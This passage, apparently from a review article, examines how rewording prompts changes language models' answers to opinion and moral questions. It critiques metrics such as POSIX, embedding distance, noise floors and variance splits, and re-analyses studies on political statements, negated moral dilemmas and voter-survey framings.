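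Errica and colleagues use "consistency" for a different measure from the one above. For two texts in the same true category, it is 1 minus the total variation distance between their pooled answers. A high value suggests that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout the category. Opinion items have no true categories, and grouping them by topic would not solve this, because there is no reason why a model should agree equally with two different statements about transport.

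Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compare the probabilities of whole replies. Let x(1) to x(N) be the wordings, y(j) the reply to wording j, and L(j) the number of tokens in that reply. For one item,

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ Σ (1/L(j)) × |ln [P(y(j) | x(i)) / P(y(j) | x(j))]|

where the sums run over all i and j. The formula takes the reply to one wording and measures how much its probability changes when another wording replaces the original. POSIX is the average of ψ over all items. If the shares in the example are the model's true probabilities, and each reply is the single token for the majority answer, ψ is about 0.80. Changing the wording therefore typically changes the probability of a reply by a factor of about 2.2.

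This method detects changes that don't reverse the answer. If a model always answers "agree", but with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under another, the flip rate is zero and ψ is 0.55. However, the researcher needs the model's probability for any given text, which many commercial services don't provide. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of wordings.

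POSIX can also be too high or too low as a measure of changes in position. Two replies that support the ban in different words may have very different probabilities. Dividing by length can also hide an important change. If the position depends on one word in a 30-token reply, a ninefold change in that word's probability adds only (ln 9)/30, or about 0.07.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 20 variants of each kind per prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the chat version of Llama-3-8B had a POSIX of 1.05 for template changes and 0.13 for paraphrases. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the larger effect, with a POSIX of 0.41 compared with 0.15 for template changes. Some of the template effect on multiple-choice questions may come from whether the reply starts with an option letter, as with Liu and Chu's templates, so a high POSIX on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily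 mean that the model's positions changed.

### Distances between free-text replies

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, measure drift in free text without labelling any positions. An embedding model turns the replies to two wordings into vectors e(i) and e(j), and the distance between them is

D = 1 − cos(e(i), e(j))

Among nine models, most of them now very old, the average distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. Li and colleagues say the score captures differences in tone, structure and style. That makes it unsuitable for measuring changes in position. "I support the ban" and "I oppose the ban" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close, while those of a one-line yes and a three-paragraph yes may be far apart.

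*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives a medical example of how much style can affect similarity scores. A model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from a description of a patient. When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the diagnosis stayed the same, but BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, fell from 0.97 to 0.75. When the syntax was changed, the model diagnosed fluid in the lungs instead, and the score was 0.67. Most of the drop therefore occurred without a change in diagnosis. Embedding distance may help a researcher choose which replies to read first, but it can't replace reading them.

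### The noise floor

To find out how much of the disagreement is due to wording, the researcher needs to know how often the model disagrees with itself when the prompt is exactly the same. This is the *noise floor*. If p(i) is the probability of "agree" in wording i, two runs of that wording disagree with probability

2 p(i) (1 − p(i))

and a run of wording i disagrees with a run of wording j with probability

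p(i) (1 − p(j)) + p(j) (1 − p(i))

If the shares in the example are the true rates, two runs of one wording disagree 31.6% of the time on average, and two runs of different wordings disagree 48.2% of the time. The difference of 16.6 percentage points is the effect of wording. For any two wordings, the disagreement between them exceeds their average noise floor by (p(i) − p(j))², which is zero only if the two rates are equal.

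With ten runs per wording, the shares are only estimates, and chance differences between them inflate the wording effect. Counting disagreements among the 45 pairs of runs within each wording gives a noise floor of 35.1%. The formula gives only 31.6% because, in effect, it also compares each run with itself. Using the higher noise floor reduces the wording effect to 13.1 points. The effect's standard error is still about 8 points, so the true effect on this item could be a few points or nearly 30.

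A *permutation test* checks whether wording has any effect. The researcher shuffles the 50 answers among the five wordings, keeping ten in each, and recalculates the wording effect. Repeating this thousands of times shows what effects chance would produce if the wording made no difference. In the example, only about one shuffle in 200 gives an effect as large as the observed one, a p-value of 0.005. For a whole questionnaire, the researcher shuffles the answers within each item and adds up the effects over all items. The p-value doesn't measure how large the effect is. With thousands of runs, even a change from 90% to 88% agreement would be statistically significant.

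Paraphrases can provide a baseline for studies that change more than the wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines edits to medical prompts, such as making the patient's language more uncertain or more colourful. An edit should change the answers more than repeating the original prompt does, and more than a harmless paraphrase does. Some edits had effects beyond sampling noise, but these were indistinguishable from the effects of a paraphrase. Without the paraphrases, a researcher might have attributed these effects to the content of the edits.

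### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the problem

At temperature zero, the model in the example would always agree in wordings 1 to 3 and always disagree in wordings 4 and 5. The noise floor would be zero and 60% of pairs of runs with different wordings would differ, so the wording effect would be 60 points instead of 16.6. At temperature 2, two runs would differ about 43% of the time within a wording and 49% between wordings, so the effect would be only 6 points. The model and the prompts are the same in all three cases, so a drift score means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature.

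Temperature zero also hides near-ties. Suppose the probabilities of "agree" were 0.51, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. The model would give the same five answers as before, so its consistency would again be 0.6, even though the wording effect at temperature 1 would be about 0.05 points. Repeated runs at a higher temperature can distinguish this model from one whose position really depends on the wording.

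High randomness can make drift look smaller. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that LLM judges whose answers varied a lot under identical prompts appeared to lose less agreement when the prompt was reworded, because their agreement was already low. They therefore flagged the 11 of 98 judge-task combinations in their main results whose agreement between identical runs was too low.

Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt doesn't always get the same answer. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies that found this variation, including on hosted services that should have been deterministic. Small numerical differences in the computation can cause it, and they are most likely to change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Errica and colleagues call their setting, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed, "quasi-deterministic".

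Ten identical answers within a minute don't show that the answer will be the same tomorrow. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that answers may vary irregularly or over long periods. A researcher should therefore alternate between the wordings rather than finish one before starting the next. Otherwise, a change on the model provider's servers halfway through could look like an effect of wording.

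If each wording gets only one run, the researcher can't measure how much answers vary when the wording stays the same, and that variation adds to the apparent effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant of each item once, so they describe the share of variance they attribute to prompts as an upper bound.

### Splitting the variance among items, wordings and runs

Romanou and colleagues derive their split from the law of total variance. For the answers to a whole questionnaire, coded as 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree",

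total variance = variance between items + average variance between wordings of an item + average variance between runs of a wording

A model may agree with some policies and not others, which is variance between items, not drift. For the car-ban item, the variance is about 0.065 between wordings and 0.176 between runs, after correcting for the small number of runs. Wording therefore accounts for 27% of the variation in individual answers to this item.

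*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states the assumptions behind a similar split. The variants must be interchangeable measures of the same thing, with the same task, content, answer format and scoring method. The random effects of items, variants and runs must be independent of each other and average zero. If one of the five wordings asked about a toll instead of a ban, the variance between wordings would partly reflect the difference between the two policies.

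Averaging over more items, wordings or runs reduces these random errors, but not the effects of choices that stay fixed throughout the study. For example, if every prompt makes the model choose between "agree" and "disagree", adding more wordings can't show how it would have answered without that restriction. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the study without the forced choice and report both results.

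A calculation of the uncertainty must also take account of *clustering*, because answers to the same item tend to be similar. A hundred items with 50 answers each give 5,000 answers. If the correlation between two answers to the same item is 0.3, they say as much about the model's average agreement as

5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3)

or about 318 independent answers. One solution is to calculate a drift score for each item and then *bootstrap* the items, which means drawing whole items at random, with replacement, and recalculating the average many times. The spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on which items are in the questionnaire. A regression that allows for repeated answers to the same item can serve the same purpose.

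### How many wordings are enough

More wordings usually help more than extra runs of the same wordings. If an item has V wordings with R runs each, the variance of its average answer is

(variance between wordings) / V + (variance between runs) / (V × R)

Suppose the researcher can make 50 calls for the car-ban item. The standard error of the average share of "agree" answers is about 0.26 with one wording and 50 runs, 0.13 with five wordings and ten runs each, and 0.07 with 50 wordings and one run each. With 25 wordings and two runs each, it is 0.08, which is almost as good, and the repeated runs let the researcher estimate the noise floor.

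Measuring the size of the drift takes more wordings than measuring the average position. If the effects of wordings roughly follow a normal distribution, the relative error in their estimated variance is about √(2/(V − 1)) for V wordings, even with unlimited runs of each wording. This error is 71% with five wordings and 32% with 20. Averaging over a hundred similar items reduces the error with five wordings to about 7%. Five wordings may therefore be enough to estimate the average drift on a questionnaire, but they give a very imprecise estimate for any single item.

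*Measured or Real?* (2026) gives some evidence on how much a single prompt can miss. It analyses the answers of 15 models to 2,365 school science questions under 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. With one configuration, the reliability of the items' measured difficulty was at most 0.65 for any model, where 1 would mean that the configuration made no difference. If g is the reliability with one configuration, the reliability of an average over n of them is

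n × g / (1 + (n − 1) × g)

A reliability of 0.65 therefore rises to 0.90 with five configurations. A reliability of 0.3 rises to only 0.68 with five and 0.93 with 32. If g is zero, averaging doesn't help, because there are no stable differences between items to find. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether a study needs more runs or more models.

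Errica and colleagues settled on 30 rephrasings because their results hardly changed when they added more. This check works for averages, but the worst result can only stay the same or get worse as a researcher tries more wordings. The additional wordings must also be different enough from the first 30. If one language model writes all the paraphrases, the results may stabilize only because it keeps producing similar sentences.

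### A test for comparing two messages

Sometimes a researcher wants to compare two messages or policies, and the effect of wording is only a nuisance. This happens in *generative surveying*, where language models play the respondents in a market or opinion survey. Helm and Priebe were studying this setting, with simulated shoppers, when they found that standard tests raise so many false alarms.

Their statistical model shows why. Let p(i) be shopper i's usual probability of saying yes. When phrasing j presents a message, the probability p(i, j) is given by

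logit p(i, j) = logit p(i) + u(j) + ε(i, j)

where logit is the log-odds. The term u(j) is the effect of the phrasing on every shopper, and ε(i, j) is its additional effect on shopper i. For the second message, the formula has another term for the real difference between the messages. The *sign test* counts how many shoppers prefer each message and treats them as independent, but u(j) affects them all. Adding shoppers makes the problem worse, since the test becomes more confident without learning anything about other phrasings.

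Helm and Priebe's permutation test treats phrasings, not shoppers, as the independent units:

1. Pair each phrasing of message A with a phrasing of message B.
2. For each pair, calculate the difference in the share of yes answers, averaged over all shoppers and runs.
3. Average these differences over all pairs.
4. Give each pair's difference a random plus or minus sign, recalculate the average, and repeat many times. If the messages are equally attractive, either sign is equally likely.
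5. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original.

They tested ten Mistral and Qwen models on two sets of phrasings of the sneaker question, where any difference a test found between the sets was a false alarm. With 50 shoppers, ten phrasings and five runs, the sign test found a difference in 71% of trials for Qwen-3-14B, while the permutation test found one in 5%, the target false alarm rate. Neither test found any difference for the smallest Qwen model, because that model always answered yes.

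Helm and Priebe also compared sneakers with boots. With 50 shoppers, 20 phrasings and five runs, the permutation test detected a difference for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model in every trial. With five phrasings and 20 runs, which take the same number of calls, it detected one in 49% of trials. They recommend using the available calls for more phrasings rather than more runs, and their simulations support this.

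However, the comparison with five phrasings probably exaggerates the benefit. Five differences have only 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs. The observed combination and the one with every sign reversed always count as at least as extreme as the observed result, so the exact p-value can't be below 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold. The reported successes with five phrasings must therefore depend on how the program approximated the p-value. Helm and Priebe acknowledge that the test is coarse with few phrasings, but describe it as only mildly conservative. A researcher needs at least six phrasings, because six lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03.

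A valid test also doesn't make the simulated shoppers representative. Shoppers simulated with Mistral's eight-billion-parameter model preferred sneakers, while those simulated with the Qwen model of the same size preferred boots. Helm and Priebe therefore advise researchers to repeat a survey with several models before acting on the results.

### Separating a position from the method of measurement

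Even a stable score may reflect the measuring method more than the model's position. Psychologists check for this with a *multi-trait multi-method* design, which measures several traits by several methods each. For example, a researcher could measure many models' economic and social positions using both forced choice and free text. Each model's economic score should be similar under both methods. If the forced-choice economic scores correlate more strongly with the forced-choice social scores than with the free-text economic scores, the method probably matters more than the position. This could happen if some models tend to agree with any statement when they have to choose.

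Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, adapt this design to language models. They represent each reply as a point in space, such as a position on economic and social axes, and split an observed difference into three parts:

observed difference = trait + method + random error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, and the method includes the wording, the language and any persona in the prompt. The Paraphrase Instability Score is the average distance between the replies to different wordings and the centre of those replies. In the car-ban example, the score is 0.25 if the share of "agree" is treated as a position on a line. The centre serves as the estimate of the model's position. A model can therefore have a stable position far from a reference point, or be close to it on average while its individual answers are widely scattered.

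The framework is conceptual, and Sakhawat and colleagues present no new measurements. They acknowledge that its scores depend on the embedding model or other method that turns text into points. The framework also does too little to separate the effect of wording from random variation. With one run per wording, the Paraphrase Instability Score includes both.

Sakhawat and colleagues' score for differences between languages divides the average distance between the centres for different languages by the Paraphrase Instability Score for one language. Each centre is an average over many replies, so it varies much less than a single reply. With ten independent paraphrases per language and no effect of language, the ratio would be about √(2/9), or 0.47. A ratio of 1 would therefore already suggest a difference between languages, although Sakhawat and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as no more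 instability than paraphrasing causes.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models' preferences among outcomes, using several instruments, or ways of asking. The main result is a ratio of variances:

dependence on the instrument = V(model × instrument × outcome) / [V(model × instrument × outcome) + V(model × outcome)]

Here V(model × outcome) measures stable differences in what the models prefer, and V(model × instrument × outcome) measures how much each model's ranking of the outcomes changes with the instrument. If the ratio is close to 1, the measured preferences are specific to a particular combination of model and instrument. Adding paraphrases within one instrument would not reveal this, because they would all share its answer format and scoring.

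## How often single answers change

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, counted a model's answer as a position only if it remained consistent under every change they made to the prompt. They took 239 statements, such as "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily", from voting advice applications in seven European countries. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote a negation and a semantic opposite. The dataset, ProbVAA, has 1,434 sentences in English translation. The researchers combined each sentence with each of six instructions, presented the answer labels in both orders, and ran every prompt 30 times, which produced more than 500,000 replies per model.

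Under a given instruction, a statement had to pass five tests:

1. Its 30 answers leaned clearly to one side. The 95% confidence interval for the share of favourable answers had to exclude both 0.45 and 0.55, which takes about 22 matching answers out of 30.
2. All three paraphrases received the same answer as the original.
3. The answer stayed the same when the labels changed places, as in "disagree or agree".
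4. The negation received the opposite answer.
5. The semantic opposite also received the opposite answer.

A model is unlikely to pass by luck. If it picked a side at random for each version of the prompt and kept it for all 30 runs, it would pass on about one statement in 64. A model that agreed with everything would pass the first three tests and always fail the last two.

Llama-2-70B gave a clear answer to more than 80% of the statements, but Mistral 7B and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did so for only about 40%. The share of statements that passed all five tests can only be lower. The table shows the models' results on some of the individual tests. The kappa values measure agreement between answers to the original wording and answers to one reworded version, on a sample of 50 statements. The last column covers all 239 statements in their original wording.

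| Respondent | Kappa, paraphrase | Kappa, negation | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | 36% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | 75% |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | not tested |

The largest Llama 2 model handled paraphrases as consistently as the students did. All the models had more trouble with negations and opposites, and the two smallest did no better on them than random answers would have.

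However, the negation column probably makes the larger models look worse than they were. Kappa reaches −1 only if the respondent agrees with half of the original statements. A model that agreed with 85% of them and reversed its answer to every negation would score only −0.34, close to Llama 2 70B's −0.36. The students' −0.69 may therefore partly reflect a more even split between agreement and disagreement. Only one of the six students gave English as a mother tongue, so native speakers might have been more consistent.

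Some of the drift between instructions may also be justified. One instruction asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and others ask whether the policy is "beneficial" or "harmful" to society in the long run. Someone might think a tax on flying would harm the economy and still support it out of fairness. The five direct prompts in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built on politicians' social media posts, raise the same problem. They ask about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support, and a post can be compatible with a person's views without the person supporting it.

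### Opinions and facts under the same changes

The models Ceron and colleagues tested might have been just as unstable on questions with known answers. To examine this possibility, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, applied the same seven kinds of change to factual and opinion questions. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures. The opinion questions came from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires about values. Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered at temperature zero and had to choose one labelled option.

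Mean consistency was 0.849 for facts and 0.787 for opinions. The results by type of change were:

| Type of change | Facts | Opinions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
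| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.407 |

Most of the gap between facts and opinions comes from the way the prompt presents the answers. Averaged over the first four rows, which change only words or spelling, consistency is 0.939 for facts and 0.917 for opinions. This difference of about 0.02 is little reason to think that opinions are far more sensitive to wording. The paraphrases rewrote the instruction, not the statement, so the study provides less evidence about the effect of rewording the policy itself.

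Kamal and colleagues identify their models only by family, without versions or sizes, so nobody can repeat the test on the same models or use it to compare small models with large ones. The statistical results also seem to contain a mistake, because the figures given for each dataset as a whole are identical to those for Gemma alone.

### What the option-order figure means

The option-order result is so low that it needs checking. The scoring program has to match each letter to its option before it compares answers. Otherwise, a model that chooses the same option after the list is reversed, and so switches from D to A, will be counted as changing its answer.

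Kamal and colleagues say that they shuffled the options "while tracking the correct answer when one exists", and they describe how they translated substitute labels, such as numbers or symbols, back to the original letters. But they don't say how they matched shuffled options on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. If the program compared letters, a model that always chose the same opinion would typically score between 0.25 and 0.5 with four options, depending on the shuffles. A model that always chose the letter A would score in the same range if the program compared the options' content. The reported 0.328 could therefore have come from a model with perfectly stable opinions or from one that ignored the options' content.

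A model can't give the correct answer to a factual question more often than it gives its most frequent answer, so its accuracy can't exceed its consistency. If the program matched the factual options properly, the models' average accuracy with shuffled options was at most 48.5%. Many models from these four families do much better than that on ARC and MMLU. So either the models were very weak, or the program compared letters on factual questions as well.

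Option order probably has some real effect, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a bias toward the letter A in every model they tested. But the size of the effect in Kamal and colleagues' study is unknown. Without the option-order row, mean consistency is 0.910 for facts and 0.863 for opinions, and these means are probably a better summary of their results.

### Five paraphrases of 200 questions

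In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) reworded the questions themselves. GPT-4o-mini wrote 200 questions on technology, public policy, work and education, along with five paraphrases of each. One of the researchers checked the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them. Five models then answered "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero.

DeepSeek Reasoner had a mean consistency of about 91%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet within about a percentage point of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower. With five paraphrases, one deviating answer lowers a question's consistency to 80%, and two matching deviations lower it to 60%. An average of 91% therefore means the answer changed on between 23% and 45% of the questions, provided that no question drew all three answers. Röttger and colleagues found rates in the same range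 when they tested two models with ten templates. The models contradicted themselves on 23% and 37% of the Political Compass propositions.

Kappa between the answers to the original questions and the answers to their paraphrases was only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the other three models. Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the lower value as greater sensitivity to wording. It could also mean that the two models answered "Yes" to almost every question, which lowers kappa even when few answers change. The two models agreed with each other on 92.9% of all prompts, which is consistent with that explanation.

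Some of the changed answers may be reasonable because the paraphrase differs in meaning from the original question. In Alhetelah and Ahmad's printed example, the original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase is "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" A government could remove the burden by giving grants to poorer students while keeping the fees, and someone can call a policy fair without wanting it. A second reader might have caught these differences in meaning.

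### Moral dilemmas with and without "not"

Negation avoids much of this uncertainty about meaning, because the two versions differ by one word. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses negations to test 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and has to answer "agree" or "disagree". Each model answered each version 30 times at temperature 0.7.

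The researchers convert the answers into support for the action, so that disagreeing with "should not rob" counts the same as agreeing with "should rob". By this measure, support among four small open models rose from 24% to 77% when "not" appeared in the proposal. The raw answers, which follow from these figures, give a different impression:

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
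|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |

If a model always took one side or the other, the two percentages would add up to 100%. The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, whether or not they contained "not". That is inconsistent, but it looks more like a habit of answering "disagree" than greater approval of robbery. Someone can coherently reject both versions of a dilemma if they think the action is permissible but not required, but human readers found that view in only one of 198 explanations that came with the answers.

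Opposite errors also cancel out in the averages. The US models look nearly coherent when averaged over all 14 dilemmas, but in the robbery case they agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2% of the time.

Elkins and Chun had two annotators read those 198 replies, including the explanations. Of the 102 replies that the conversion had counted as support for the action, 39 did not support it, and 25 of these argued against it. The prompt may partly explain these mismatches. It contained no question and didn't specify what the model was supposed to agree with, so "disagree" could have expressed disapproval of the robbery rather than of the proposal. The required format also put the decision before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning step had to give its decision before writing any argument. The explanation contradicted the decision in 32% of the small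 models' replies, compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones.

Using the annotators' labels, the researchers estimate that support for the action across all models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The automatic conversion, with every model weighted equally, shows a rise from about 28% to 42%. The annotated sample is too small to establish that support fell, since only nine of the sampled replies to "should" had counted as support, but it doesn't confirm the large rise either.

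One of the paper's examples is also hard to reconcile with its measure. In a dilemma about a soldier who has orders to fire on a building, the small models reportedly supported firing 100% of the time, both with and without "not" in the prompt. Elkins and Chun conclude that the models ignored the negation. On their scale, though, a consistent model should show equal support in both versions, so either the figure or the conclusion must be wrong.

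### Longer framings and the sensitivity index

Elkins and Chun added two longer framings, "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" and a negative version, "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store". Disagreeing with the negative version counts as support for the robbery, but a model might disagree only because the sentence seems to say that nobody should save the daughter. Measured support with the negative version was 100% among the small models and 57% among the US ones. The researchers caution that more than the negation has changed.

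The Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest level of support across the four framings minus the lowest, averaged over the dilemmas. It ranges from 0.86 for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.42 and GPT-5.2 0.37. Every score was higher than sampling noise alone would produce. But because the index uses the two most extreme framings, it is closer to a measure of worst-case drift than of ordinary drift, and the longer framings may account for much of the difference in support.

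A companion paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), tested 23 models on the same dilemmas and found an average swing of 0.52. It treats all four framings as logically equivalent, so its average has the same weakness. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 there instead of 0.18, which suggests that a single model's score depends heavily on details of the analysis or on which replies the program could read.

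### Which changes matter most

Ordinary paraphrases changed answers at similar rates in the two studies that report consistency. About 11% of answers to opinion questions differed from the majority answer in Kamal and colleagues' test, as did about 9% of the best models' answers in Alhetelah and Ahmad's. The comparison is rough because one study reworded instructions, the other reworded questions, and they tested different models.

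Changing the layout and option labels had a larger effect, with 26% and 23% of opinion answers, respectively, differing from the majority. Negation also produces more inconsistency than paraphrase, both in Ceron and colleagues' results and in the moral dilemmas, but it is a different kind of test because the model has to change its answer to stay consistent. A model that always agrees or always disagrees scores perfectly on paraphrases and as badly as possible on negations, so a test that uses only paraphrases would not detect this habit.

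The number of items that change at least once also depends on the model. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested each political question in three wordings. Every model reversed its stance at least once, and Mistral did so in 11 cases. Most of the other reversals were isolated.

### Size and reasoning

The best evidence that larger models change their answers less comes from the three Llama 2 models, because they belong to one family and had similar training. As the number of parameters rose from 7 to 13 to 70 billion, kappa under paraphrase rose from 0.52 to 0.63 to 0.89, and the share of statements with the same answer under all six instructions rose from 36% to 52% to 75%. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found a similar pattern with paraphrased parliamentary motions. Models with about seven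 billion parameters changed their votes most often, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. Huang and colleagues summarise earlier work on the World Values Survey that also found larger models generally more robust, though paraphrases affected every model tested.

Comparisons between models from different companies are less informative about the effect of size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so their stability may have causes other than size. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training and reasoning matter more than size, but they give a size for only one of their five models, Llama 3 70B. In the moral dilemmas, larger models tended to be less sensitive to framing, but the relationship was weak. Elkins and Chun point out that the smallest models ran locally in a compressed form, which could have affected their answers. In the companion paper, which tested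 more models, the correlation with size was −0.26 and not statistically significant.

Reasoning may help especially with negation. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can work out what "disagree" would mean. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 on the sensitivity index, compared with 0.47 for the version without reasoning. In the companion paper, the drop was smaller for Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, from 0.39 to 0.32. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the versions may also differ in their training. There is even less evidence that reasoning helps with paraphrases, since DeepSeek Reasoner was at most one point more consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

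### Fragile topics

The moral dilemmas about money, business and war had the highest average sensitivity scores, at 0.63 to 0.65. Those about medicine, education and science scored 0.36 to 0.38, and legal ones scored 0.45. Elkins and Chun suggest that established medical ethics may give models a clearer pattern to follow. But each field had only two dilemmas, so the difference could just as well come from the particular stories. In the companion paper, for example, a dilemma about patient confidentiality showed almost no sensitivity to framing, perhaps because the rule against disclosing a patient's secrets is unusually well known.

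Political topics are harder to rank. Flan-T5 answered too few statements on migration or on law and order reliably for Ceron and colleagues to describe its position on them. But ProbVAA has only 16 labels linking statements to migration policy and 19 to law and order, compared with 55 for economic policy, so a model has fewer chances to give a reliable answer on those two topics. The strength of a model's preference for one answer is probably a better guide than the topic to how often that answer will change. The study of parliamentary votes found that models with a strong tendency toward one answer changed it less often, as expected if narrow preferences are easier to reverse.

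### Models released in 2026

A search for item-level rewording tests on opinion questions found none known to include a model released in 2026. The newest models identified in the studies above, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025. Kamal and colleagues may have used newer ones, but they don't report which versions they used.

The closest evidence comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), which repeated prompts without rewording them. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of US presidents for their long-term effect on the country, from −5 (very harmful) to +5. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6. Each chatbot received the same prompt twice a day, and the order of the actions changed daily.

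When the prompt was identical, the Claude models scored the same action with opposite signs in less than 1% of pairs of runs, Mistral's chatbot in 2.3%, and Gemini in almost 4%. The average difference between two runs was 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and 0.55 for Mistral. From one day to the next, the average difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the new order of the actions, since a day's news could hardly change the verdict on a policy from years earlier. If he is right, reordering the actions affects these models' scores even when every sentence stays the same, though usually not enough to reverse a judgment.

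These results may not carry over to ordinary opinion questions. The prompt asked for judgments based on evidence, not for agreement with a statement, and it defined the points on the scale in terms of lives, income and institutions. It also presented all 40 actions together, so a model could use its scores for some as a reference for others. These features could make the answers steadier than answers to a single question about, say, a ban on cars.

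A few actions still divided the replies. Across all chatbots and days, the expansion of parole and asylum admissions received a positive score in 54% of replies, a negative one in 29% and zero in 17%. Scores for the reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5. Part of this spread comes from differences between the chatbots, but items like these are the obvious ones to test first when rewording prompts for current models. Such a test should use fixed model versions where possible. On six days of the month, Sonnet 5's replies gave a different training cutoff date, and its scores shifted on the same days. A researcher who had changed the wording on those days could easily have attributed the shift to the new wording.

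## Whether a model's overall leaning survives rewording

Many studies combine a model's answers to place it on a left-right scale, or to find the country whose survey answers are most similar to the model's. This *overall leaning* can stay the same even when rewording the prompt changes many of the individual answers.

Suppose a questionnaire has 100 statements, and a model's score is the share of its answers that are left-wing. The model gives 60 left-wing answers in one wording, and 20 of its 100 answers change sides in another. If ten move each way, the score stays at 60%. If each change is equally likely to go left or right, the score moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of

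√(f/N)

where f is the share of answers that change sides and N is the number of statements. That is 4.5 percentage points here. With 2,500 statements and the same flip rate, it is only 0.9 points.

A bias that affects all the answers doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose a new format makes the model more willing to agree, so all 20 changes go from "disagree" to "agree". If agreeing is always the left-wing answer, the score rises by 20 points, and adding more statements doesn't reduce the error. If agreeing is left-wing for 70 statements and right-wing for 30, about 14 answers move left and 6 move right, so the score still rises by 8 points. Using equal numbers of both kinds of statement would cancel most of this bias, but it wouldn't help with a template that pulls answers toward one political side, whether the model expresses that side by agreeing or disagreeing.

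Added randomness can also shift the score. Suppose a model gives 90 left-wing answers and 10 right-wing ones, and heavy misspelling gives each answer a 20% chance of flipping. On average, 18 answers move right and 2 move left, so the score falls from 90% left-wing to 74%.

### Five framings of a voter survey

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) reports the broadest test of rewording. The study put 92 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters, to 43 models at temperature zero. The original prompt told the model to pretend to be a US voter and answer "Support" or "Oppose". Three variants kept the voter role but reworded the instruction with "imagine", "state" or "indicate". A fourth dropped the role-play, and a fifth told the model to answer as an LLM. For each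 variant, the researchers calculated kappa between the model's new and original answers, counting refusals and unclear replies as a third category.

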